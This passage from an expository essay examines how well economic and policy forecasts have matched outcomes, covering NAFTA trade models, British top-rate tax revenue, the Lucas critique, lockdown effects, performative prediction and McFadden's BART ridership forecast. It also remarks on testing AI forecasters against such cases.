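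Shikher had advantages over the forecasters of 1992. The outcome was already known, and the estimates of non-tariff barriers came from 1999 to 2001, after NAFTA had begun, because the source had no earlier ones. Fox and colleagues, who used the same estimates, argue that the pattern of barriers across industries had probably changed little. They may be right, but matching NAFTA's known effects is still easier than forecasting them, which the 1992 models failed to do.

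Kehoe's different explanation concerns products that countries barely trade. An Armington model scales up existing trade. If Mexico sells Canada no wrenches before an agreement, the modeller has to set Canadian demand for Mexican wrenches to zero, and no tariff cut can then raise it. Kehoe and Ruhl examined 1,900 pairs of countries over 25 years and found that trade growth after trade agreements came disproportionately from products that the partners had traded little or not at all. There are many such products. In 1989, 1,326 products made up the bottom tenth of Canada's exports to Mexico by value, compared with six in the top tenth.

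Canada's metal exports to Mexico are an extreme case. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) reports that barely traded products made up 73 percent of these exports in 1989, but only 14 percent of American metal exports to Mexico. Over the next twenty years, the Canadian exports grew by 2,699 percent and the American exports by 86 percent, both relative to Mexican GDP.

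### A rule with almost no economics in it

Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl turned this finding into a forecasting rule. They take the least-traded products that together make up a tenth of one country's exports to another, and work out what share of each industry's exports they account for. The higher the share, *s*, the more the industry should grow:

growth = α + β*s*, with β greater than zero.

The rule can rank industries without tariff data, wage data or input-output tables. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome for the Mexican imports that Sobarzo's model forecast poorly.

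Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach then compared the rule with GTAP on exports in both directions under four later agreements: the United States with Australia and with Chile, and China with Chile and with New Zealand. GTAP's correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero. The rule's correlations averaged 0.49 and were higher than GTAP's for all eight export flows, though both were close to zero for Chilean exports to China. The comparison excludes two cases in which something other than tariffs clearly drove trade. Fracking had transformed American petroleum exports to Chile, and mad cow disease had raised the price of Australian beef in the United States, where a quota still limited imports.

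They also compared the rule with a newer NAFTA model by Caliendo and Parro, which, like Shikher's, builds on Eaton and Kortum's work. The model's correlations averaged −0.01 over the six flows between the three countries, and the rule's averaged 0.33. But two of the six flows are between Canada and Mexico, so a simple average gives them a third of the weight, although they make up about 1 percent of NAFTA trade. Without them, the model averages 0.27 and the rule 0.24.

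Fox and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.86 for GTAP with its standard elasticities, while Kehoe and colleagues reported zero. Differences in method help explain the gap. Fox and colleagues studied NAFTA, left out trade between Canada and Mexico, sorted products into eight broad industries and pooled the country pairs. Kehoe and colleagues studied other agreements, used up to 42 industries and scored each direction of trade separately. Neither team is wrong, but the higher correlation offers some reassurance only to a ministry with a broad question, such as whether textiles will gain more than paper. A ministry deciding which of 42 industries will need retraining money can't rely on it.

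Removing the links between industries from Caliendo and Parro's model hardly changed its average correlation (−0.05 without them, −0.06 with them). This should worry modellers whichever score they prefer, because those links are a main reason for building such a large model.

Kehoe acknowledges a weakness of the rule by calling it "atheoretical". It does not forecast wages, prices or whether an agreement makes a country better off. Barely traded products also grow quickly in economic booms, with or without a trade reform. The rule may therefore pick out industries that would have grown anyway, which is a forecast of the baseline and not of the policy effect. A correlation between forecasts and outcomes is not enough to distinguish growth caused by the policy from growth that would have happened without it.

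### Spain's tax reform and the other events of 1986

When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, it replaced a complicated set of indirect taxes with a value-added tax. A team of economists had built an equilibrium model of the reform in 1985 and 1986. *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model* (1995), by team members Kehoe, Polo and Sancho, concluded that the model had predicted changes in relative prices and the use of resources well, particularly once they added other shocks that had hit the economy. Kehoe's 2014 figures show how much the model's accuracy depended on adding those shocks.

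| Change in consumer prices, 1985–86 | Actual | Model, reform only | Model, other shocks only | Model, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.8% | −2.3% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Clothing | +2.1% | +5.6% | +0.9% | +6.6% |
| Medical services | −0.7% | −4.8% | +0.6% | −4.2% |
| Transport | −4.0% | +2.6% | −8.8% | −6.2% |
| Correlation with actual, all nine sectors | | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With only the tax reform included, the model looks as poor as the NAFTA models. It predicted that transport would become more expensive in 1986, but transport became cheaper that year, when the world oil price collapsed. Including the other shocks raises the correlation between forecast and outcome to 0.94. That figure overstates how well the model predicted the tax reform's effects, because the other shocks alone give a correlation of 0.87, and nobody knew about them when the government was deciding.

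A fairer check, using the same table, is to subtract the effect of the shocks from the actual change and compare the remainder, which the reform should explain, with the model's prediction. For food, the remainder is 1.8 minus 4.0, or −2.2 percent, and the model predicted −2.3 percent. For transport, it is +4.8 percent, and the model predicted +2.6 percent. The model got the sign right in eight of the nine sectors, but the changes it predicted for clothing and medical services were several times too large. This is a much better result than a correlation of −0.08 suggests, but it holds only if the model got the effects of the shocks right.

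The pattern reverses for the government's budget. Across five items of revenue and spending, the model's results had a correlation of 0.99 with the outcome when it included only the reform, and −0.70 when it included only the shocks. The reform was the main influence on Spanish taxes that year, but only one of several influences on prices. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how much else affects the outcome, even when the model and the policy stay the same.

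### Using the tariffs themselves to isolate their effect

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, propose a test that does not require listing the other shocks. Any actual change is the policy's true effect plus the effect of the other shocks. If a model has the policy's effect right, subtracting its prediction from the actual change leaves only the effect of the other shocks. If the government did not choose its tariffs in response to those shocks, the remainder should be unrelated to which products it taxed.

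In an invented example, a government puts a tariff on two of four products. A model predicts that the tariff will raise the prices of those two by 8 percent and leave the other two prices unchanged.

| Product | Tariff | Predicted price change | Actual price change | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | +8 | +18 | +10 |
| B | Yes | +8 | −4 | −12 |
| C | No | 0 | +9 | +9 |
| D | No | 0 | −11 | −11 |

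The model's prediction for every price is off by at least 9 points, and the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes is only 0.36. But its errors average −1 for both the taxed and the untaxed products, so it got the effect of the tariff exactly right. If it had predicted a rise of 20 percent for A and B, the correlation would still be 0.36, because correlation does not depend on scale. The errors on the taxed products would average −13, however, and the difference from the untaxed products would reveal the mistake.

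The general formula is

β = (1/*N*) Σ *z*ₙ (Δ*y*ₙ − Δ*x*ₙ).

Here *N* is the number of outcomes, Δ*y*ₙ is the actual change in outcome *n*, Δ*x*ₙ is the change the model predicts the policy will cause, and *z*ₙ measures how exposed that outcome was to the policy. In the example, *z* is +1 for a taxed product and −1 for an untaxed one. The first model gives β = (10 − 12 − 9 + 11)/4 = 0. The second gives −6. A correct model gives zero on average, and a statistical test checks whether β is further from zero than chance would explain.

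A tariff on steel also affects the price of cars, so a yes-or-no *z* is too crude. The preferred version adds up all the tariff changes, weighting each by how strongly it affects the outcome in the model. It also gives more weight to outcomes that matter more for national income. With these weights, β estimates the model's average error about the country's welfare, as a percentage of GDP, provided the model gets the relative effects of different tariffs right.

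Adão and colleagues applied the test to the tariffs that the United States and its trading partners, above all China, imposed on each other in 2018 and 2019. Fajgelbaum and colleagues had used an equilibrium model to estimate that the trade war cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP. Across 24,193 export prices, import prices and tariff revenues, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual changes was 0.04, a failure by the standards of the NAFTA studies. However, even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.04 with the actual changes if the effects of other shocks had about 600 times the variance of the effects of the tariffs. The estimate of β was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.23, so the test did not reject the model.

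Failing to reject the model does not confirm it, because the standard error, 0.23 percent of GDP, is more than five times the predicted loss. The 95 percent range for the model's average error runs from about −0.3 to +0.6 percent of GDP, so the data are consistent with tariffs that did several times more harm than predicted and with tariffs that did some good. The test did reject several versions of the model with different elasticities, especially of foreign demand for American goods. It also rejected some of the original model's predictions when Adão and colleagues examined export prices, import prices and tariff revenues separately. The welfare estimate may have passed the test partly because combining the three hid those errors, much as errors in the two halves of the Affordable Care Act forecast offset each other.

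The test also depends on how the government chose its tariffs. If officials had targeted products whose import prices were already falling, that decline would look like an error in the model. And because the test compares more exposed products with less exposed ones, it cannot detect an error that shifts every outcome equally. If the tariffs had strengthened the dollar and made all imports 2 percent cheaper, a model that missed this could still pass. Within those limits, the test could be useful for AI systems. Its simplest form needs only a prediction for each product and a record of the tariffs, so an evaluator could apply it to a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

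### Austerity and the growth forecasts of 2010

Macroeconomists have used the same idea, on far fewer cases, to test forecasts of government budgets and growth. After 2010 many European governments cut spending and raised taxes, and their economies grew less than forecasters had expected. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Blanchard and Leigh (2013) tested whether growth fell further short of forecasts where governments had planned more austerity. They took the IMF's forecasts from early 2010 for 26 European economies and compared the errors over the next two years with the budget tightening each government was planning at the time.

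Each extra percentage point of GDP of planned tightening was associated with growth about one point lower than forecast. If forecasters had judged the effect of austerity correctly, their errors would have been unrelated to the size of the planned tightening. If they had assumed that tightening by 1 percent of GDP would reduce output by 0.5 percent, the result implies that the true effect was about 1.5 percent. A government that planned to tighten by 4 percent of GDP would then have expected to lose 2 percent of output but lost about 6 percent.

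The governments that planned the most austerity, though, tended to have the heaviest debts and the weakest banks, which could have slowed growth by more than forecasters expected even without austerity. Blanchard and Leigh added measures of debt and banking trouble to their analysis, and the result held. The European Commission objected that borrowing costs had risen unexpectedly in the same countries. The *Financial Times* found that the result was much weaker without Greece and Germany, which is a serious problem in a sample of 26. The relationship also faded in later forecasts, possibly because forecasters had learned from their mistake. The IMF's forecasts combined models with the judgement of its country teams, so the errors are not evidence against any one equilibrium model. They do suggest that many forecasters made the same mistake about a policy's effect at the same time, as analysts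 once did about the take-up of American welfare.

### Whether central banks' models beat simple forecasts

A different kind of test is whether the DSGE models that central banks use can forecast the economy at all. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested a standard DSGE model on American inflation and growth during the calm years before the 2008 financial crisis. The model forecast about as well as a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's staff, but all three did very poorly in absolute terms and explained little of what happened.

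Edge and Gürkaynak did not conclude that the model was useless, because a central bank that does its job well offsets any rise in inflation it can foresee, leaving only the unforeseeable part. Similarly, if a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, even an engineer with a good model of the boiler will find it hard to forecast the temperature better than someone who predicts 20 degrees every day. But only the engineer can say how much fuel it would take to heat the room to 25. Edge and Gürkaynak also point out that a wrong model may imply that inflation is unpredictable too, so poor forecasts in such a period are not evidence for the model.

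A language model that predicts next year's inflation better than a central bank has shown that it can forecast the baseline. It may still be unable to predict the effect of a rise in interest rates, particularly if people change their behaviour when policy changes.

### The tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs on most of its trading partners, and many economists predicted serious damage. Several commentators have since asked why the direst predictions did not come true, including Khor (2026) in *The Tariff War That Wasn’t*. In *Why didn’t Trump’s tariffs crash the economy in 2025?*, on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Jeffrey Frankel judged it fairly safe to say that the damage so far had been smaller than predicted.

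Importers ended up paying different tariffs from the ones forecasters had analysed. According to the Tax Foundation, an American research group, the average applied rate peaked at 21.5 percent, but tariff policy then changed more than 50 times and the rate had fallen to 13.6 percent by the end of the year. The Irish Times (2026) puts the rate at 14.1 percent at the end of September, about half what the White House had announced, and attributes the gap partly to exemptions for Canada and Mexico and uneven enforcement. A forecast of the effects of a 21.5 percent tariff is conditional on that rate, which held only briefly, so the forecast could be correct even though the predicted damage never came.

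Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, estimates that importers actually paid an average tariff of about 10 percent, on imports worth about 14 percent of the American economy. If sellers passed on the whole cost, prices would rise by roughly 1.4 percent, compared with 3 percent at a tariff rate of 21.5 percent. The blog reports that prices did rise, but modestly. This fits the lower figure better, though it could also mean that sellers absorbed part of the cost.

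Timing also complicates the comparison. Companies rushed goods into the country in the first four months of 2025, before most of the tariffs applied, and could sell from those stocks for a while. A government shutdown in October and November then left gaps in the price statistics. In a version of the article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Frankel expected more of the effects to appear in 2026. He may be right, but a forecast without a date can always come true later, so evaluators should hold forecasters to any date they originally gave.

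A proper evaluation would rerun each model with the tariffs importers paid each month and check whether its errors were larger for the products with the largest tariff changes. More than 50 policy changes provide plenty of variation for this test. But the exemptions were not random. If officials exempted the goods whose prices were about to rise most, the exempt products would be a poor guide to what would have happened to the taxed ones without the tariffs.

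## When people respond to the policy or to the forecast

People can respond to a policy before it takes effect, as companies did when they rushed goods into the United States ahead of the 2025 tariffs. Responses can make a policy forecast wrong in three ways. People may respond to the policy more or less strongly than the forecaster assumed. The policy may change the habits that produced the data used to estimate the model, so that a relationship that held for decades no longer does. People may also respond to the forecast itself and so change the outcome it predicted.

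### The revenue from a higher top tax rate

Most tax models leave out behaviour. Creedy and Kalb (2005), in *Behavioural Microsimulation Modelling for Tax Policy Analysis in Australia*, note that such models are sometimes said to show the "morning after" a tax change, before anyone has altered their working hours or spending. The Australian model they describe does predict working hours. It calculates each person's after-tax income at several possible lengths of working week (11 for a single person) and selects the length that best fits the person's estimated preferences. But it assumes that anyone who wants more hours can find them and that wages stay the same.

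For taxes on high incomes, economists often put the whole response into one number, the elasticity of taxable income: the percentage rise in reported income when people keep 1 percent more of each extra pound. It covers shorter hours, early retirement, emigration, tax avoidance and evasion alike. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, show how it determines the revenue from a small rise in the top rate:

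revenue gain = mechanical gain × [1 − *e*·*a*·*t*/(1 − *t*)].

The mechanical gain is the extra tax the government would collect if nobody changed their behavior. The elasticity is *e*, and *t* is the top tax rate. The number *a*, which describes the tail of the income distribution, is the average income of people in the top bracket divided by the average amount by which their incomes exceed the threshold.

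Suppose the top rate applies above £150,000 and the people who pay it earn £364,000 on average. They exceed the threshold by £214,000, so *a* is 1.7. The government raises the rate from 40 to 41 percent. If nobody responds, each of them pays 1 percent of £214,000, or £2,140 more. But they now keep 59 pence of an extra pound instead of 60, a cut of 1.67 percent. With an elasticity of 0.45, their reported income falls by 0.75 percent, or £2,730, and the government loses 40 percent of that, about £1,090. Its net gain is £1,050 per taxpayer, roughly half of the mechanical gain. The loss is this large because the extra tax applies only to the £214,000 above the threshold, while the 0.75 percent fall applies to the whole £364,000.

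| Share of the mechanical gain lost (*a* = 1.7) | *e* = 0.35 | *e* = 0.45 | *e* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rate 40% | 40% | 51% | 62% |
| Top rate 50% | 60% | 77% | 94% |
| Top rate 60% | 89% | 115% | 140% |

A tax rise loses money when this figure is above 100 percent. Revenue peaks at *t* = 1/(1 + *a*·*e*), which is about 57 percent for an elasticity of 0.45. This rate includes every tax on an extra pound of income, such as National Insurance, so the peak for income tax alone is lower. The formula also treats income that people move to another year, or into a form that is taxed differently, as permanently lost to the government. Saez and colleagues warn that this can mislead, and in Britain such shifts made the response very hard to measure.

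### Britain's 50 percent rate

In April 2010 the British government raised the rate of income tax above £150,000 from 40 to 50 percent. *The additional rate of income tax*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, sets out the original estimate. About 300,000 people would owe an extra £7.5 billion if they did not change their behaviour. The Treasury assumed an elasticity of 0.35 and expected changes in behaviour to reduce that by £4.9 billion, leaving £2.6 billion for 2012–13.

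Two years later the tax authority, Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), examined the first tax returns. The government raised its assumed elasticity to 0.45, and the estimated yield for 2012–13 fell to £0.6 billion. The amount of income subject to the new rate had barely changed, so nearly all of the revision came from the elasticity. A change of 0.1 could remove more than three-quarters of the yield because the yield was a small difference between two large amounts. (The OBR based the £0.6 billion on the cost of returning to 40 percent, and says that estimating the original rise afresh would give a higher figure.)

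The lower figure is also an estimate. To calculate the response, HMRC had to predict what high earners would have reported at the old rate, using the stock market and the incomes of people just below the threshold. According to the BBC's *Budget 2012*, the prediction for 2010–11 was about £107 billion, while actual incomes came to £87 billion. But part of that £20 billion gap arose because the government had announced the rise a year ahead, and high earners brought roughly £18 billion of income forward into 2009–10 to pay 40 percent on it. The 2010 estimate had not accounted for this shift.

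Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, report that under HMRC's method, around 70 percent of the £18 billion came out of 2010–11 and the rest out of later years. On these rounded figures, timing explains about £13 billion of the gap and a lasting response explains £7 billion. Browne and Phillips consider 45 percent more plausible, which would leave £12 billion as a lasting response. They also added data that HMRC had not had.

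| Estimated elasticity | From 2010–11 incomes | From 2011–12 incomes |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC's original analysis | 0.48 | |
| HMRC's method, fuller data | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Browne and Phillips's timing of the shifted income | 0.58 | 0.95 |

Taken at face value, the bottom row means that the 50 percent rate lost money. But the margins of error are so wide that the estimates do not differ significantly from one another or from zero. The government had also called the rate temporary, so some people may have put off income until it fell, which would make the lasting response look larger than it was. Browne and Phillips conclude that the rate could have raised or lost substantial sums. HMRC had similarly said in 2012 that the yield was probably £1 billion or less and might be negative, in a passage quoted by the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2013).

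In *The effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts*, the OBR reported in 2014 that high earners had paid less tax in 2011–12 than HMRC had projected. However, income from savings and dividends had been weak and the financial sector had struggled, so the shortfall did not prove that the additional rate had raised little. The yield remained uncertain even with the new data, so an evaluator who marked an AI system's forecast against the official estimate of £0.6 billion would be comparing one estimate with another.

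The uncertainty was large enough to affect the next decision. When the government cut the rate to 45 percent in 2013, the official estimate of the cost was about £100 million a year. In *50p tax*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculated that the cut would cost about £700 million if the elasticity were 0.35, which was well within the plausible range.

### When a policy changes the habits in the data

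Before 2010, the best British estimate of the elasticity was 0.46, which economists had derived from tax changes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Governments had since closed some tax reliefs, and high earners may have found it easier to work abroad, so nobody could be sure that the old estimate still applied.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a more general version of this point, now known as the Lucas critique. The large economic models of the time had the form

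*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, ε*ₜ*).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is the numbers that modellers estimate from past data. To forecast the effects of a new policy, they changed *x* and kept θ the same. But θ reflects the decisions of people who expected policy to go on roughly as before. If the government starts to behave differently and people notice, their decisions change, and so does θ.

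Inflation was the most important example in 1976. In an invented economy, output rises above normal by half of any unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. For decades inflation varies around 2 percent and everyone expects 2 percent. A modeller who plots the data finds a reliable line: output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1. The government concludes from the line that it can get more output by accepting more inflation, and raises inflation permanently to 6 percent.

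| | Expected inflation | Forecast output above normal | Actual output above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | +2% | +2% |
| After people partly adjust | 4% | +2% | +1% |
| After people fully adjust | 6% | +2% | 0 |

The model would pass any held-out test on the earlier decades and would correctly predict the first year of the new policy. But it would be wrong about whether higher inflation would keep output high, which is what the government wanted to know.

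Forecasts can also underestimate a policy's effect, as Lucas showed for tax credits on business investment. Economists had forecast the credits' effect as if firms expected each one to last forever. A permanent 10 percent credit reduces the price of a 100 machine to 90 both this year and next, so a firm has no reason to hurry. If the firm expects the credit to end before next year, it expects to pay 100 then, so it buys now. For a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five years without it, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard forecast. In the extreme case of a credit that comes often but never lasts, the effect was about 7 times the forecast. He added that assuming more realistic delays in investment would probably reduce these figures.

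Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this had no bearing on whether they could evaluate policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, so the models followed people's changing habits without explaining them. That works for forecasting next quarter's output, but a minister wants to know what will happen after the habits have changed. Lucas thought economists could still assess a policy that follows a stable, well-understood rule, such as a tax credit that starts automatically in every recession. He saw no hope of accurate forecasts for one-off measures, because nobody can tell what people will expect next.

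Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was mainly criticising, tested his argument by looking for shifts in behaviour around changes of policy. They found that the relationships in their models broke down less than the argument had led many to expect, and they generally attributed the simultaneous rise of unemployment and inflation in the 1970s to other causes. These findings are compatible with Lucas's argument, since he expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, and a relationship breaks down only to the extent that it depends on expectations about policy. The findings do mean that an official cannot dismiss a forecast just by citing the Lucas critique. But a gradual shift is hard to detect in noisy data, so a test that finds no break is weak evidence that none occurred.

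British taxes offer a similar informal test. The earlier reforms gave an elasticity of 0.46, and HMRC found 0.48 after 2010, despite more than twenty years and many changes in tax law in between. The match suggests that people's response to taxes was stable, but it may be luck, because later estimates for the reform HMRC studied range from 0.31 to 0.95.

### Empty shops in the pandemic

Habits can also change at the same time as a policy, but for other reasons. In the spring of 2020, American states and counties ordered people to stay at home because of COVID-19, and visits to shops and other businesses fell by 60 percentage points. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) attributed only 7 of those points to the legal restrictions.

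*Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a study that used mobile phone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May. The study compared businesses in the same commuting area but in counties with different lockdown rules. Visits collapsed on both sides of the county boundary, and only a little further where an order applied. They had begun to fall before the orders and fell further where more people were dying, and customers moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones. This suggests that people stayed away mainly out of fear.

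A model that held behaviour fixed, assuming people would have kept shopping as usual without an order, would have attributed the full 60 points to the order, more than eight times the estimate. Its baseline would have been wrong because people would still have been afraid without the policy. It would also have forecast that repeal would bring the customers back. When states did lift their orders, visits recovered only modestly, by about as much as the orders had reduced them.

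The comparison measures only what differed between neighbouring counties. If a governor's televised warning or one county's order frightened people across the whole area, both sides of the boundary would have lost customers and the study would have counted that loss as voluntary. The orders had a small effect on the total, but Goolsbee and Syverson found that they moved a significant amount of custom from restaurants and bars to food shops, and from businesses that officials classed as nonessential to essential ones. Forecasters could have ignored the orders almost entirely when predicting total spending, but would have had to account for them when predicting which firms would need support.

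### Forecasts that change their own outcome

During an epidemic, a frightening forecast can itself keep people at home. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what it predicted. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

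Suppose a health ministry forecasts next winter's flu admissions. If it forecast none, nobody would take precautions and hospitals would admit 100,000 people. Each extra thousand in the forecast persuades enough people to get vaccinated to prevent 500 admissions. In thousands,

outcome = 100 − 0.5 × forecast.

If a ministry ignores how people react to its forecast, it publishes a forecast of 100,000 cases and only 50,000 people fall ill. To be right, the forecast must equal the number of people who fall ill after it is published. With *F* in thousands, this means *F* = 100 − 0.5*F*, which gives *F* = 66.7. If the ministry publishes 66,700, people take just enough care that 66,700 fall ill.

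Grunberg and Modigliani's proof holds for any reaction without sudden jumps. The reaction can be drawn as a curve on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every point where the two are equal. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break must touch this diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

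Government decisions often make outcomes change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose the ministry closes schools whenever the forecast exceeds 60,000 admissions, and that there would be 20,000 admissions with schools closed and 80,000 with them open. Any forecast above 60,000 would then prove too high, and any other forecast too low. No single number is right, though the ministry could publish one conditional forecast for each option. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

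Even where a correct forecast exists, the ministry has to find it. It could publish the previous winter's outcome as each year's forecast. If it started with a forecast of 100, it would then publish 50, 75 and 62.5, and each error would be half the size of the one before. If people reacted three times as strongly, so that the outcome was 100 − 1.5 × forecast, the correct forecast would be 40. But a ministry that started with a forecast of 50 would see an outcome of 25, then publish 25 and see 62.5, and its errors would keep growing.

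### A stable forecast is not always a good one

AI developers follow a similar routine when they retrain a model on the data that arrive after its release. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this settles down. They write θ for a model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the data that result once people act on that model's forecasts, and ℓ for the size of its error on a case *Z*. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

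θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

A stable model fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining returns the same model. In the flu example, the stable forecast is 66.7. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data shift only moderately when the model changes. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift, γ how sharply the error curve bends around its lowest point, and β how sensitive the slope of that curve is to the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

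A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error. To find the model with the smallest error, the developer has to test each candidate on the data that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads rises with the forecast. Suppose that chance is 60 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast.

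| | Forecast chance of heads | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reaction | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Smallest error | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The forecast with the smallest error is wrong about the chance of heads. Its error is smallest because the forecast itself makes heads more likely, which makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who rewarded an AI policy adviser for accuracy alone would reward steering as well as learning.

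Good calibration doesn't rule out harm of this sort. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate forecasts, in a statistical sense related to calibration, are always achievable, however people react, but it also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the largest possible error. Suppose a regulator gives each of 100 small banks a 50 percent chance of failing, worried depositors withdraw their money, and 50 banks fail. If the regulator had put the chance at zero, depositors would have stayed calm and none would have failed. Both forecasts are calibrated, and the regulator couldn't tell from the record of the first that the second was possible.

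Hospitals face the same problem with individual patients. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that predict which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high score and the patient dies, the prediction counts as correct. When a model predicts which patients will have to return to hospital, a high score can prompt extra care that keeps the patient well, so the prediction looks like a mistake.

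### What a model trained on the past inherits

An AI system trained on past text or data can have all three problems. A language model can take its elasticities from published research, but that research does not establish whether Britain's top rate of income tax raised money. If the model gives an elasticity of 0.45, it may only be repeating an official assumption.

An AI system's data also come from people who lived under earlier policies. In *Predictive economics*, a review of machine learning in economics, Pereira (2025) reports that machine-learning models adapted faster than conventional ones to the shock of COVID-19 because developers could retrain them flexibly. But their forecasts can deteriorate when the structure of the economy changes, especially if they miss how people react, and Pereira considers the Lucas critique still relevant. Retraining is a faster version of the corrections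 forecasters were already making in 1976. It helps only once the new behaviour is in the data, which is too late for a minister deciding whether to adopt the policy.

Once officials act on a system's forecasts, its next training data will include outcomes that it helped to cause. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this with German records of job seekers from 1975 to 2017. Employment offices can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for long, and offer those people training. If the training works, many of them find jobs. A model retrained on the results could then class similar people as low risk, and the office would stop offering them the training that had helped. Rodemann and colleagues prove that the more an institution changes people's outcomes by acting on forecasts, the less reliably it can learn from the data. In the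 worst case, the people in a pilot behave as forecast while the wider population does the opposite, so a successful pilot in Bavaria could mislead an agency about the rest of Germany.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if at least a small part of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably constrained retraining converges on the direction of that part, however strongly the model influences the rest. Hardt uses this result to explain why language models can remain stable when developers train them on text that other models wrote. However, the result does not guarantee that retraining finds the size of that part, which a treasury usually needs to know.

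Language models may also have an advantage here, because their training text describes how people adapted to policies as well as how they behaved before. Saez and colleagues recall that Americans rushed to sell assets in 1986, before a higher tax on capital gains took effect in 1987. Despite this precedent, the British Treasury made no allowance in 2010 for people bringing income forward. A language model that had learned from the American episode might have included this possibility in its forecast, whereas a conventional model with a single elasticity cannot represent income moving between years.

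It is easier to raise the possibility that people will adapt than to predict a figure such as £18 billion. Written accounts may also exaggerate how much people adapt, because the news is more likely to cover a rush to beat a tax deadline than a reform that hardly anyone reacted to. To test whether a language model has learned how people adapt, or only that they sometimes do, an evaluator could use a tax rise announced after the model's training data ended. The model would have to forecast separately how much income people will move to another year and how much will disappear permanently.

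## Testing economic models on results kept out of their estimation

Economists have long tested their models in much the same way as one can test a language model on a newly announced tax rise. They estimate a model on data from people the policy has not yet reached, forecast the policy's effect, and compare the forecast with data not used in the estimation. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes an example involving a company pension plan that rewarded workers for staying until 55 and leaving before 65. In 1982 the firm added a bonus for workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before 1982 to forecast how many would leave. A model in which workers plan ahead forecast this more accurately than a simple statistical model.

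A test like this is also relevant to the Lucas critique. If a model captures only the habits people formed under the old policy, it should predict poorly after a large change in the rules.

### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s San Francisco was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls setting out to forecast its ridership before it opened. Planners at the time mostly used "gravity" models, which estimate traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. These models were of little use for forecasting demand for a new means of transport. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled how each chose to get to work.

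A model of this kind treats every way of travelling as a bundle of features, such as its cost, its journey time and the walk to the stop. People's choices between cars and buses show how much time or money they will give up to avoid a longer walk. The modeller describes the railway by the same features and works out how many people would prefer it. In McFadden's version, the multinomial logit model, the probability that a traveller picks option *i* is

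*P*ᵢ = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ),

where *V*ᵢ is the value of option *i* given its features, and the sum covers all the options. In 1975, with BART running, the team interviewed the same people again.

| Share of journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

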